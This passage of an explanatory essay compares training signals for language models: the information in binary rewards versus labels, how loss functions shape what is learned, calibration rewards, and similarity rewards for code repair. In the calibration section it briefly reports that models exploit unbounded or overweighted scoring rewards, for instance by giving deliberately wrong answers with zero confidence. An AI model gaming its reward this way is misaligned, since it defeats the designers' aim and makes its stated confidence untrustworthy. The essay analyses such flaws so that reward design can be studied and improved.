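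The penalty that grows with k is a worst-case result for a learner that considers every label plausible. For such a learner, k would be enormous in language tasks, since an answer of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰ forms. Erez and colleagues cite earlier work in which k counts only the labels that some candidate rule gives for the input. A trained language model already gives nearly all of its probability to a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the effective k may be small.

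### Rewards and the complexity of the task

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) had already made a more general argument about rewards. The argument concerns AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that favours short explanations of what it observes. Let R be the relation between questions and acceptable answers, and K(R) its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes R.

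If the agent sees examples of questions with their answers, it can learn R from far fewer than K(R) examples, because one example can carry many bits. It still needs some reward to learn that it should answer the questions, but that takes only a small, fixed number of bits, however complicated R is. If the agent sees only the questions, the rewards have to supply all of R, or about K(R) bits. A binary reward carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least K(R) attempts. Hutter expects it to need many more in practice, because early attempts nearly always fail.

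The difference can be very large when the facts are arbitrary. A table of 1,000 customers and their randomly chosen four-digit PINs has no short description, so K(R) is about 13,300 bits. A learner shown the correct PINs can copy the table from 1,000 examples, each containing about 13.3 bits. A learner that gets only "right" or "wrong" as feedback needs an average of about 5,000 guesses per customer, or a total of 5 million, even if it never repeats a guess.

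Hutter offers this reasoning as motivation, not as a theorem. Using chess as his example, he says an agent could in principle learn from a reward of 1 for each win, but that this would probably be too slow, and he suggests showing it sensible games instead. How much the learner gets from each result depends heavily on its success rate. A beginner who plays a master learns almost nothing from each loss, whereas a program that plays a copy of itself wins about half of its decisive games, so each result gives it close to one bit of information.

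K(R) also measures how many bits a learner needs if it starts with nothing. A learner that already knows most of R needs only enough bits to specify the rest, which is important for language models.

### When computation is the obstacle

A learner can have enough information and still be unable to use it in a reasonable time. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves a result of this kind by constructing environments in which predicting labels is easier than learning to reach every part of the environment. The proof assumes that a certain code-breaking problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

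Their simplest example has a hidden state, which is 0 or 1. The learner observes a random string of bits u and one further bit:

(parity of u at certain secret positions) + (hidden state) + (noise)

All additions are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The parity is 1 if u has an odd number of 1s at the secret positions and 0 otherwise. The noise is 1 with probability ½ − δ, where δ is small, so it is almost a coin toss. The observation also includes an encrypted copy of the state, which the learner could read if it knew the secret positions. The learner then chooses 0 or 1 to add to the state and receives an observation of the new state. To reach state 0 reliably, it has to work out the current state and choose the same number.

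In the prediction problem, each observation comes with a label that agrees with the hidden state with probability ½ + ε. Adding the label to the final bit cancels the state and leaves a noisy parity, which is correct with probability ½ + 2δε. The exploration problem has no labels, so the learner can cancel the state only by combining the two observations from an episode and allowing for its own action. Both observations contain the heavy noise, so the result is correct with probability ½ + 2δ². If δ is 0.01 and the labels are right 75% of the time, these probabilities are 50.5% for prediction and 50.02% for exploration.

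Finding secret positions from noisy parities is a standard hard problem in cryptography. Golowich and colleagues assume that when δ is small, the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ. Under this assumption, exploration is much harder than prediction. The simple example requires the learner to reach the state almost as reliably as possible, but they extend the result to longer episodes and less demanding goals. Under a different cryptographic assumption, they also prove that in some environments with rewards, a learner can't find a good policy efficiently even when given a solver for the prediction problem.

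These environments are artificial, and Golowich and colleagues list several cases where reinforcement learning does reduce to prediction. These include tasks with a single decision, tasks where somebody has already collected data from every relevant part of the environment, and environments where each action has a predictable effect. Writing text is similar to the third case, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. But it doesn't have the small set of hidden states that the proofs assume, so the result doesn't establish how hard exploration is for language models.

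### The dispute over language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text. This stage, called *pre-training*, is supervised learning in which the next token is the label. Many then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the information in the two stages.

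With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 16 bits in pre-training. The model soon learns to predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token carries about 3 bits for most of training. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters by the number of tokens in its training data and also gets about 3 bits. This shows that the model could store this much information, but not that it has learned it.

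In reinforcement learning with a binary reward, the model receives at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that a model writes about a million tokens, which would lower the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token, roughly a million times less than in pre-training.

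A binary reward gives a full bit per attempt only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it gives 0.08 bits on average. If an untrained model has to guess a one-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000, a binary reward gives about 0.0002 bits on average and a label gives 16.6. This helps explain why developers start with labels and turn to rewards once the model sometimes succeeds.

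If the model's probabilities are accurate, a label carries at least as much information on average as a reward, because it shows whether any given guess was right. Rewards can appear more informative once the success rate passes 50%. For a correct answer with a probability of 0.9, the label carries −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, while the reward carries 0.47 bits on average. However, the label's figure covers only the case where the likely answer is correct, while the reward's is an average over both outcomes.

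Reinforcement learning works surprisingly well given how little information it uses. One possible explanation is that some bits are more valuable than others. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) write that bits are a means to reward, so an agent should weigh how hard each bit is to get against how useful it is. Most of the bits in pre-training concern details such as an author's choice of synonym, while a reward for a correct answer is about the task itself. Ord partly agrees. He says that the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little, so his argument could be much weaker than it first seems.

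In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used this idea to predict that SFT would need to change a model more than training with binary rewards would. With k attempts at a problem, binary rewards provide at most k bits. The attempts contain much more data, but only the rewards show which attempts were better. Over many attempts, features that lead to success are reinforced repeatedly, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. A worked solution used for SFT doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the phrasing along with the mathematics.

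To test this, they limited how much training could change. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes each weight matrix W of the model and adds a small adjustment:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. The P matrices are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

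Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems. They used GRPO with a reward for an exactly correct final answer, and tried several step sizes for each number of parameters:

| Trainable parameters | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
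| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable parameters. On harder mathematics, training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised the average score over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Three passes through the problems with four attempts each produce 90,000 rewards, which could carry tens of thousands of bits, so one bit per attempt was plenty for this task. Reinforcement learning reached 91% by adjusting the same kind of parameters as SFT, so good values existed and SFT didn't fail for lack of capacity. SFT seems to have settled on different values because it was trained to reproduce the example solutions.

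But 208 bits are far too few to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been there already. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have changed only the model's style, for instance by making its answers longer. Their figures give this some support. In the experiments on harder mathematics, they quote an earlier study's GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model. If a different test set-up can add 12 points without training, part of the rise from 76% to 91% may come from how the model presents its answers.

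Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score, and they barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. They tested the models only on mathematics.

The comparison with SFT has another weakness, which they acknowledge. The model did not write the example solutions itself, so SFT may have done worse because of where the solutions came from and not because of the lack of rewards. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) removed this difference by fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and then report a count, sum or similar result. Both methods used the same 100 problems and the same program to check answers, and each had 19,200 attempts to learn from.

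With problems of mixed difficulty, fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 67.3% to 69.6%, and GRPO raised it to 78.8%. With easy problems, fine-tuning processed almost four times as many tokens as GRPO and still finished 8.4 percentage points behind. The number of bits doesn't easily explain these results, since fine-tuning receives a signal on every token. But GRPO also learns from wrong answers and keeps generating new attempts as the model improves. On a smaller set of problems, generating new answers in three rounds of fine-tuning closed about 30% of the gap.

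Chaudhry also ran GRPO with a reward decided by a fair coin toss. This reward carries one bit per attempt, the most a binary reward can, but no information about the task. The model's score fell to 47.7%, well below where it started. This was a single run, but it illustrates why counting bits is not enough to measure how much a reward tells the learner about the task.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ord's calculation explains why reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from and why training on long tasks takes so much compute. The relevance of the bits explains the rapid gains, which the calculation does not, provided that the model is already close to solving the task. Chaudhry found that it often was. With 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems, slightly more than the models trained with GRPO. GRPO instead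 improved the success rate of a single attempt. None of this suggests that a binary reward could efficiently teach a model 1,000 random PINs.

Ord's own explanation for the gains is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing agents, where training on one Atari game usually made another harder to learn. He therefore expected the shift towards reinforcement learning to bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pre-training grew. The experiments with 13 parameters can't test this because they used only mathematics for training and testing.

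## How the choice of error measure decides what is learned

In many tasks, the correct answer varies even when the input stays the same. Suppose a bus is on time on 40% of days, 1 minute late on 30% and 10 minutes late on 30%. A learner has to predict the delay and knows nothing else about the day. No single prediction is right every day, so the best one depends on how the designer measures errors.

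With squared error, the average loss for a prediction a is

0.4a² + 0.3(a − 1)² + 0.3(a − 10)²

The slope of this expression is 2(a − 3.3), so the loss is lowest at 3.3, the mean delay. The bus is never 3.3 minutes late, but a prediction of 3.3 has an average squared error of 19.4, compared with 30.3 for a prediction of 0.

With absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 1 minute. Raising the prediction slightly from 0 makes it worse on the 40% of days when the bus is on time and better on the other 60%. Raising it from 1 makes it worse on 70% of days. How much later the bus is on the remaining 30% doesn't affect the best prediction. If it came 1,000 minutes late on those days, the median would still be 1, while the mean would rise to 300.3.

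If the learner earns a reward of 1 for an exactly correct prediction and 0 otherwise, it should always predict the mode (the most common delay), which is 0.

With log loss, also called cross-entropy, the learner gives a probability for every possible delay instead of a single prediction. The average loss is lowest, at 1.09, when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A learner that gives a delay of 0 a probability of 0.98 and the other delays 0.01 each has an average loss of 2.77. The full distribution is enough to calculate the mean, median and mode, but none of those three is enough to recover the distribution.

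If a reward is given for landing within some tolerance of the target, the best prediction depends on the tolerance. If the prediction has to be within 1 minute, anything from 0 to 1 succeeds on 70% of days. If it has to be within 5 minutes, a prediction of 5 succeeds every day, although it is never exactly right.

| Signal | Best response |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.3 (the mean) |
| Absolute error | 1 (the median) |
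| Reward for an exact hit | 0 (the mode) |
| Reward for landing within 1 minute | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Reward for landing within 5 minutes | 5 |
| Log loss | Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 |

Rewards for single predictions also discourage variety. A policy that draws its predictions from the true distribution is exactly right on 34% of days (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), while one that always predicts 0 is right on 40%. Under squared error, drawing from the true distribution gives an average loss of 38.8, twice the 19.4 from always predicting the mean.

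If the target never varies and the learner can work it out, all these signals have the same best response. If the learner can't work it out, a question with a single correct answer is much like the bus example. A model may face many questions that it cannot tell apart, where 40% have one answer and 60% have other answers. The error measure then determines which answer the model learns to give.

### Mean and mode in human reaching

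People also respond differently to the two kinds of feedback. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that found this difference. Participants held the handle of a robotic arm under a mirror that hid their hand, and tried to hit a target. A cursor represented the hand, but on every reach the computer shifted it sideways by a random amount. The shifts came from a skewed distribution, so the most common shift differed from the average.

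In the second experiment, 90 participants made 500 reaches each towards a target 14 mm wide. The shift was 14 mm to one side on 60% of reaches, zero on 20%, and 14 mm to the other side on 20%. (Half of the participants had the mirror image of this distribution.) There were three groups of 30:

- The error group saw a dot where the shifted cursor passed the target.
- The reward group never saw the cursor. When it hit the target, the target doubled in size, a pleasant sound played and the participant earned 2 Canadian cents.
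- The third group received both kinds of feedback.

The average shift was 5.6 mm, and Cashaback and colleagues calculated that participants would minimise squared error by aiming 5.4 mm to the side of the target. The reward group had to aim 10.7 mm to the side to hit the target as often as possible. This is less than the most common shift of 14 mm because people's hands also varied from reach to reach, which made the three shifts overlap and moved the peak of the combined distribution towards the middle.

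Aims settled after about 100 reaches. The reward group's average aim had a 95% confidence interval of 7.1 to 10.8 mm, which includes the best aim for hitting the target but not the best aim for minimizing squared error. The error group's average aim was indistinguishable from 5.4 mm. The group with both kinds of feedback behaved like the error group, although this meant missing the target more often and earning less.

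However, a rough calculation from the published figures, counting any landing on the target as a hit, suggests that this group could have raised its hit rate only from about 35% to 39%. The reward group had even less to gain but still moved towards the mode, so the weak incentive alone doesn't explain why people who saw their errors ignored the rewards.

The first experiment supports the same conclusion. Thirty participants in three groups of ten made 2,000 reaches each. Two groups received only error feedback, with shifts skewed in opposite directions, and the third also received rewards. For the groups with right-skewed shifts, the mode was 0 mm, the median 5 mm and the mean 10 mm. On reaches where participants could not see the cursor and had to rely on what they had learned about the shifts, the average compensation across the groups was only about 1 mm from the mean. Cashaback and colleagues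 also fitted a model in which the penalty for an error is its size raised to some power. The best-fitting power averaged 1.99, very close to squared error. This experiment is weaker evidence about competing signals, because the third group could earn rewards only on reaches where it also saw the cursor clearly.

Error feedback doesn't always dominate. Cashaback and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Trommershäuser and colleagues, in which people saw a reward area and an overlapping penalty area on a screen and aimed where they would earn the most. Those people knew where the rewards were, whereas participants in the shifted-cursor experiments probably adapted without realising it.

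The type of feedback also matters less when the disturbance is constant. Kunavar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations*, rotated the cursor's path by a fixed 30 degrees. Some participants saw the cursor throughout, some saw only their final error, and others found out only whether they had hit the target. All three groups converged on the same movements. When the rotation stopped, those who had seen the cursor throughout kept compensating the most, so the groups had learned in different ways.

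### Rewarding accurate confidence

A language model trained with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones is in a similar position to the reward group. It does best by giving the most likely answer. If it also states its confidence, it gets the same reward whether it writes 40% or 99%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this reward encourages guessing when the model is uncertain.

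The policy's own probabilities don't stay *calibrated* either. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. But the expected reward is highest when one answer has all the probability, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

The solution is to add a *proper scoring rule*, a score for probabilities that is best on average when they match the true ones. Log loss is one such rule. Another is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states q, the average Brier score is

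p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by stating q = p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this into the training of language models. The model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. At q = 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.64 and a wrong one earns −0.16. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their method improved it. *RL-ARC* (2026) later adopted the same combined reward.

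A model can maximise this reward only by giving its best answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states that probability as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for more likely answers. For the bus, the model earns an average of 0.16 by answering 0 with 40% confidence and 0.09 by answering 1 with 30% confidence. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence, its confidence is also accurate, but it earns nothing.

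With log loss in place of the Brier score, a deliberate mistake would earn more than the best answer whenever that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. For example, answering 0 with 40% confidence would earn an average of −0.27, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this problem, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that log loss is vulnerable because it has no upper limit. Putting too much weight on the penalty can also make a deliberate mistake the better choice. Tripling the Brier score would lower the average reward for the honest answer to −0.32.

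*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit rewards of this kind on practical datasets. Damani and colleagues had earlier tried exploitable rewards but found no clear evidence that models exploited them.

Even a good calibration reward of this form teaches the model only part of the distribution. The model learns to answer 0 with 40% confidence, but the reward does not depend on how the other 60% is divided between 1 and 10.

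### A reward that trains the whole distribution

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, used rewards to train every probability at once. Their model reads a question with a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. During training, it draws 32 answers from its own probabilities. The reward for an answer a is

r_a = d_a − p_a

where d_a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and p_a is the probability the model gave it. A confident mistake therefore costs more than a hesitant one, and a correct answer earns more if the model thought it unlikely.

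The average policy gradient for any reward is Σ r_a∇p_a, so here it is

Σ (d_a − p_a)∇p_a = −∇ ½ Σ (p_a − d_a)²

The right-hand side is the gradient that reduces half the Brier score, summed over all the options. Subtracting the average reward of the 32 answers only multiplies this gradient by 31/32. The learner never receives the label, but on average its updates follow a proper scoring rule.

In the bus example, suppose the model gives a delay of 0 a probability of 0.9 and the other two delays 0.05 each. Answering 0 then earns an average reward of 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, while each of the others earns 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Training moves probability from 0 to the other delays until the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Every answer then earns an average of zero, so further training doesn't change the probabilities on average.

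The derivation treats the reward as a fixed number when computing the gradient. If the gradient also included the effect of p_a on the reward, the learner would settle on the wrong probabilities. With two options, one of which is always correct, it would give the correct option a probability of only 75%.

Gan and colleagues also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With two possible answers, dividing makes the advantages depend only on which answer has the higher reward and how often each was drawn. The size of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which the reward was meant to measure, then has no effect.

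They compared this reward with ordinary training on labels, using both log loss and the Brier score. The first 200 of 1,000 training steps used labels in both cases. On 10,027 test questions, the reward-trained model scored 71.7% and the label-trained model 72.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.076 with rewards and 0.093 with labels, and was smaller with rewards in all three runs. However, the reward-trained model's probabilities were not better in every respect, because it committed to an answer on 21.6% of questions that lacked the necessary evidence, compared with 17.5% for the label-trained model.

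A designer who has the labels gains little by hiding them from the model and rewarding its sampled answers instead. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that training directly on the scoring rule leads to the same optimum without the noise of sampling. The reward is useful when only bandit feedback is available, meaning that the designer learns the score of the answer the model gave but not the scores of the alternatives.

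### Rewards for predicting numbers

Language models write numbers one token at a time, and ordinary training on labels gives no credit for closeness. If the target is 100, then 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit, although 101 is off by 1 and 200 is off by 100. Distance is easy to define for numbers, unlike for text, code or images, so a reward can be based on it directly.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, first trained small networks with cross-entropy to write numbers digit by digit. They then continued training with reinforcement learning, using the negative squared error of the whole number as the reward. They tested GRPO and ReMax, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the reward for the model's most likely answer. For each test input, they sampled 128 predictions from the model and took either the median or the mean.

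The table shows root-mean-square error, averaged over 100 prediction tasks with data in tables. Lower is better.

| Training | Median of predictions | Mean of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Digit labels only | 0.548 | 0.533 |
| Digit labels, then the best penalty for distant digits | 0.546 | 0.531 |
| Digit labels, then squared-error reward (GRPO) | 0.532 | 0.527 |
| Digit labels, then squared-error reward (ReMax) | 0.519 | 0.515 |

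A different penalty is best in each column. A conventional network that outputs a single number and trains directly on squared error scored 0.556.

Cross-entropy trains a whole distribution, and the first row shows that summarizing it by its mean instead of its median reduces the error by 0.016 with no further training. The ReMax reward reduces the error by a further 0.018, only slightly more. A perfectly learned distribution would leave nothing for the reward to improve, so the reward presumably helps because the learned distribution is imperfect and a single wrong digit can cause a large numerical error.

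ReMax does better than GRPO mainly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When the models wrote numbers in base 10, GRPO had an error of 0.563. Removing the division lowered it to 0.548, close to ReMax's 0.546. Chen and colleagues suspect that the division biases the gradient.

The bus example suggests what that bias might be. Suppose the model's predictions cluster around 3.3 minutes. On days when the bus is 10 minutes late, the predictions' squared errors differ widely, which pushes the prediction up strongly. On other days the errors differ less, so the downward pushes are weaker, but they are more frequent and balance the upward ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the pushes about equally strong. The downward pushes then outweigh the upward ones because they occur on 70% of days, and the prediction moves from the mean towards the median, so a designer who chose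 squared error would end up with something close to absolute error.

The squared-error reward also made the model's predictions less varied, as the theory predicts. On one task, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its spread, fell by more than half. Single predictions improved, but when Chen and colleagues drew many predictions and kept the one closest to the target, the model trained only on labels did better.

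Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger model that reads computer programs and predicts their memory use or running time. The reward improved the model's ranking of programs, raising the rank correlation from 0.935 to 0.967 on one dataset and from 0.536 to 0.598 on the other. But the predictions explained only 8% of the variance on the first dataset and none on the second. One possible reason is that they computed the reward on a transformed scale that compresses extreme values. The best prediction is then the mean on that scale, which can be far from the mean in bytes or seconds. More training on labels did even worse on the second dataset, raising the root-mean-square error from 1.1 to 16.4.

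Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, also used a tolerance reward to train models to read values from charts without printed numbers. For a relative error d below 2%, the reward is (1 − d/0.02)², and beyond that it is 0. The reward falls fastest for the smallest errors, so a reading 1% off already loses three quarters of it, although Zhang and colleagues describe the curve as gentle for small errors and steeper near the limit.

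Such a narrow window gives a model that reads poorly almost nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with worked examples, then chose 3,400 problems that the model solved only some of the time for a second stage. This stage raised the larger model's score from 61.9% to 66.0%, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the curve from that of the additional training.

A smoother alternative is e^(−αd), which never reaches zero. *Unleashing Perception-Time Scaling to Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model to estimate lengths, perimeters and areas in pictures of simple shapes. The share of estimates within 10% of the correct value was 53.0% with α = 1, 64.7% with α = 3 and 36.0% with α = 5.

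The steepness α can change the best answer as well as the speed of learning. If d is the error in minutes, the best prediction for the bus under this reward is 1 when α is below about 0.12 and 0 when it is higher. A shallow curve therefore acts like absolute error, while a steep one acts like a reward for exact hits. The shapes have exact measurements, so the drop at α = 5 is more likely to come from the difficulty of learning when only very close estimates receive much reward than from a change in the best answer.

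## Rewarding similarity to a reference answer

For text, code and images, the designer first has to choose a measure of closeness. The target is also often a *reference*, one correct output among many. For example, a bug may have dozens of possible fixes, and the designer has only the one that a programmer wrote.

For text, the classic measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Deleting the "u" turns "colour" into "color", so the edit distance between them is 1.

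*Sequence similarity* is a related measure that ranges from 0 to 1. The version in Python's standard library finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then repeats the search in the text on either side of it. If M characters match and the two strings have T characters in total, the score is 2M/T. "Colour" and "color" share "colo" and "r", so they score 2 × 5 / 11, or 0.91.

The usual measure for boxes drawn on an image is *intersection-over-union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 squares, one shifted sideways by 5, share an area of 50 and cover 150, which gives 0.33. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) devotes a chapter to this measure as a graded reward. Boxes that don't overlap score 0 whether they are one pixel apart or a thousand, so the score doesn't show whether a model that always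 misses is getting closer.

The distance from a point to a region doesn't have this problem. It is 0 inside the region and otherwise the length of the shortest line to it. Suppose a button covers 100 to 140 horizontally and 200 to 220 vertically. A click at (143, 224) is 3 pixels too far right and 4 too far down, so its distance is 5 pixels.

### Comparing a patch with a developer's fix

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to repair code using the public record of bugs and fixes that open-source developers leave on GitHub. The model received a bug report, the full text of the files the developer had changed, and some related files that needed no changes. It reasoned about the bug and wrote its edits, which a program converted into a *patch*, a list of changed lines in a standard format. An attempt with the wrong format earned a reward of −1. Any other attempt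 earned a reward equal to the sequence similarity between its patch and the developer's.

The similarity reward needs only the two patches. Running the repaired program would have checked the repair more directly, but it takes a lot of compute, and many projects have no ready-made environment to run in.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 bugs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on worked solutions to bugs from the same collection, mixed with general coding and conversation data. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs that checks fixes by running software tests. In this comparison, each model received the files that needed changing and wrote one edit.

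| Model | Correct format | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original model, majority vote over 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model seems to come from formatting. About 44% of the original model's correctly formatted edits fixed the bug, compared with 36% for the model trained on similarity, although the original model may have formatted its edits correctly mainly on easier bugs. The comparison with SFT is more informative, because both trained models nearly always got the format right. The model trained on similarity fixed 5.2 percentage points more bugs than the SFT model. Software tests determined whether a bug was fixed, so resemblance to the developer's patch can't by itself explain the difference.

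Wei and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the developer's and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. The model learned the format about as well but fixed fewer bugs. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, which they attribute to how widely real patches vary.

As a rough illustration, suppose a patch has 200 tokens and the model has a 97% chance of choosing the same token as the developer at each point. It would reproduce the whole patch about once in 440 attempts. When all 16 attempts at a bug earn 0, GRPO makes no update from them. The penalty of −1 still separated well-formatted attempts from badly formatted ones, which probably explains why the model learned the format.

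### When the closer patch is the wrong one

A similarity reward assumes that outputs closer to the reference are better, but this can be false. Suppose a Python function should reverse a piece of text, but a bug makes it return the text unchanged. The developer's fix is `return s[::-1]`, which steps through the text in reverse.

| Version | Does it work? | Edits from the reference | Sequence similarity |
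|---|---|---|---|
| `return s[::-1]` | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| `return s[::1]` | No | 1 | 0.96 |
| `return s` (the original bug) | No | 6 | 0.73 |
| `return ''.join(reversed(s))` | Yes | 19 | 0.39 |

The second version lacks only the minus sign, so it steps forwards and returns the text unchanged. The last version works but scores lower than leaving the bug in place. If half of a group's attempts were the second version and half the last, GRPO would give the broken code an advantage of 1 and the working code −1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage fixes that work in a different way.

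However, a few bad cases don't necessarily make the reward harmful, because training responds to averages. Suppose the model writes output i with probability pᵢ, and each update multiplies that probability by

1 + η(sᵢ − s̄)

where sᵢ is the output's similarity to the reference, s̄ is the model's average similarity, and η is a small step size. (A real policy gradient weights the outputs somewhat differently.) Let P be the probability that an output works. Adding up the changes over all working outputs gives

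ΔP = η · P(1 − P) · (S₁ − S₀)

where S₁ is the average similarity of the working outputs and S₀ that of the failing ones. The success rate therefore rises if the working outputs that the model currently writes resemble the reference more, on average, than the failing ones do. This seems likely early in training on real bugs, when many failing patches change the wrong part of the file.

The condition can stop holding later, when most of the remaining failures are near copies of the reference. Suppose the model writes the developer's fix 10% of the time, the version with `reversed` 40% of the time and the broken version without the minus sign 50% of the time. The working outputs have an average similarity of 0.51 and the failing ones 0.96, so the next update lowers the success rate. Under this simplified rule, repeated small updates lower it from 50% to about 21%. The success rate then recovers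 slowly, because the developer's fix scores only 0.04 more than the broken version. If the model never wrote the developer's fix, it would end up writing the broken version every time.

Rewarding similarity can also favour a wrong answer when the model can't work out what the reference is. Suppose the reference is equally likely to be 10:15, 11:45 or 20:45, and the reward is the share of characters that match. Any of the three earns 0.73 on average. The answer 10:45 is never correct, but it earns 0.80 because it differs from each of them by only one character. A prediction of 3.3 minutes for the bus had the same flaw under squared error.

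So a similarity reward is safe if the model can work out the reference and S₁ stays above S₀ throughout training. The second condition always holds if every correct output gets the top score and every wrong output gets less, so the designer should measure distance to the whole set of correct outputs rather than to one of them. This is difficult for code because nobody can list all the working patches.

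### Comparing meaning instead of characters

One way to approximate that set is to ask a language model whether two patches do the same thing. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put this question to Kimi-Dev-72B, a coding model, and used the probability it gave to "YES" as the reward. They call this *semantic* similarity, as opposed to *lexical* similarity, which compares the characters. An exact copy of the reference earned 1, a patch that couldn't be parsed earned −1, and a patch that left the code unchanged earned 0, which prevents a model from earning 0.73 for `return s`.

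They also chose this reward to avoid running code. Earlier projects that ran each patch in its own isolated environment had trained on only about 10,000 problems, because managing so many environments is difficult.

To compare the two kinds of similarity, Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each. They also tried versions that replaced any similarity score below 0.5 with 0. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed, averaged over four runs. The model received the files that needed changing in the first results column, and the four files a search ranked highest in the second.

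| Reward | Correct files given | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical, low scores set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic, low scores set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Semantic similarity did better than lexical similarity in both settings. Setting low scores to 0 helped only the lexical reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while low semantic scores are still informative. This is plausible, since two patches that share 30% of their characters may have little more in common than variable names and punctuation. GRPO can also magnify small differences between low scores, because a group split evenly between 0.2 and 0.3 gets the same advantages as one split evenly between 0 and 1.

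But the evidence is weak. Semantic similarity beats plain lexical similarity by 0.4 points with the correct files, or two bugs out of 500, and by 1.1 points with the search. Removing low lexical scores adds only 0.2 and 0.4 points. All four rewards improved results by more than they differed from each other.

*SeCuRepair*, a system for repairing security flaws, gives similar but also limited evidence. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) reports that a reward based on meaning led to a 7.67% relative gain in CodeBLEU over a reward based on BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference. CodeBLEU also scores resemblance to a reference, so the result doesn't show that the system repaired more flaws.

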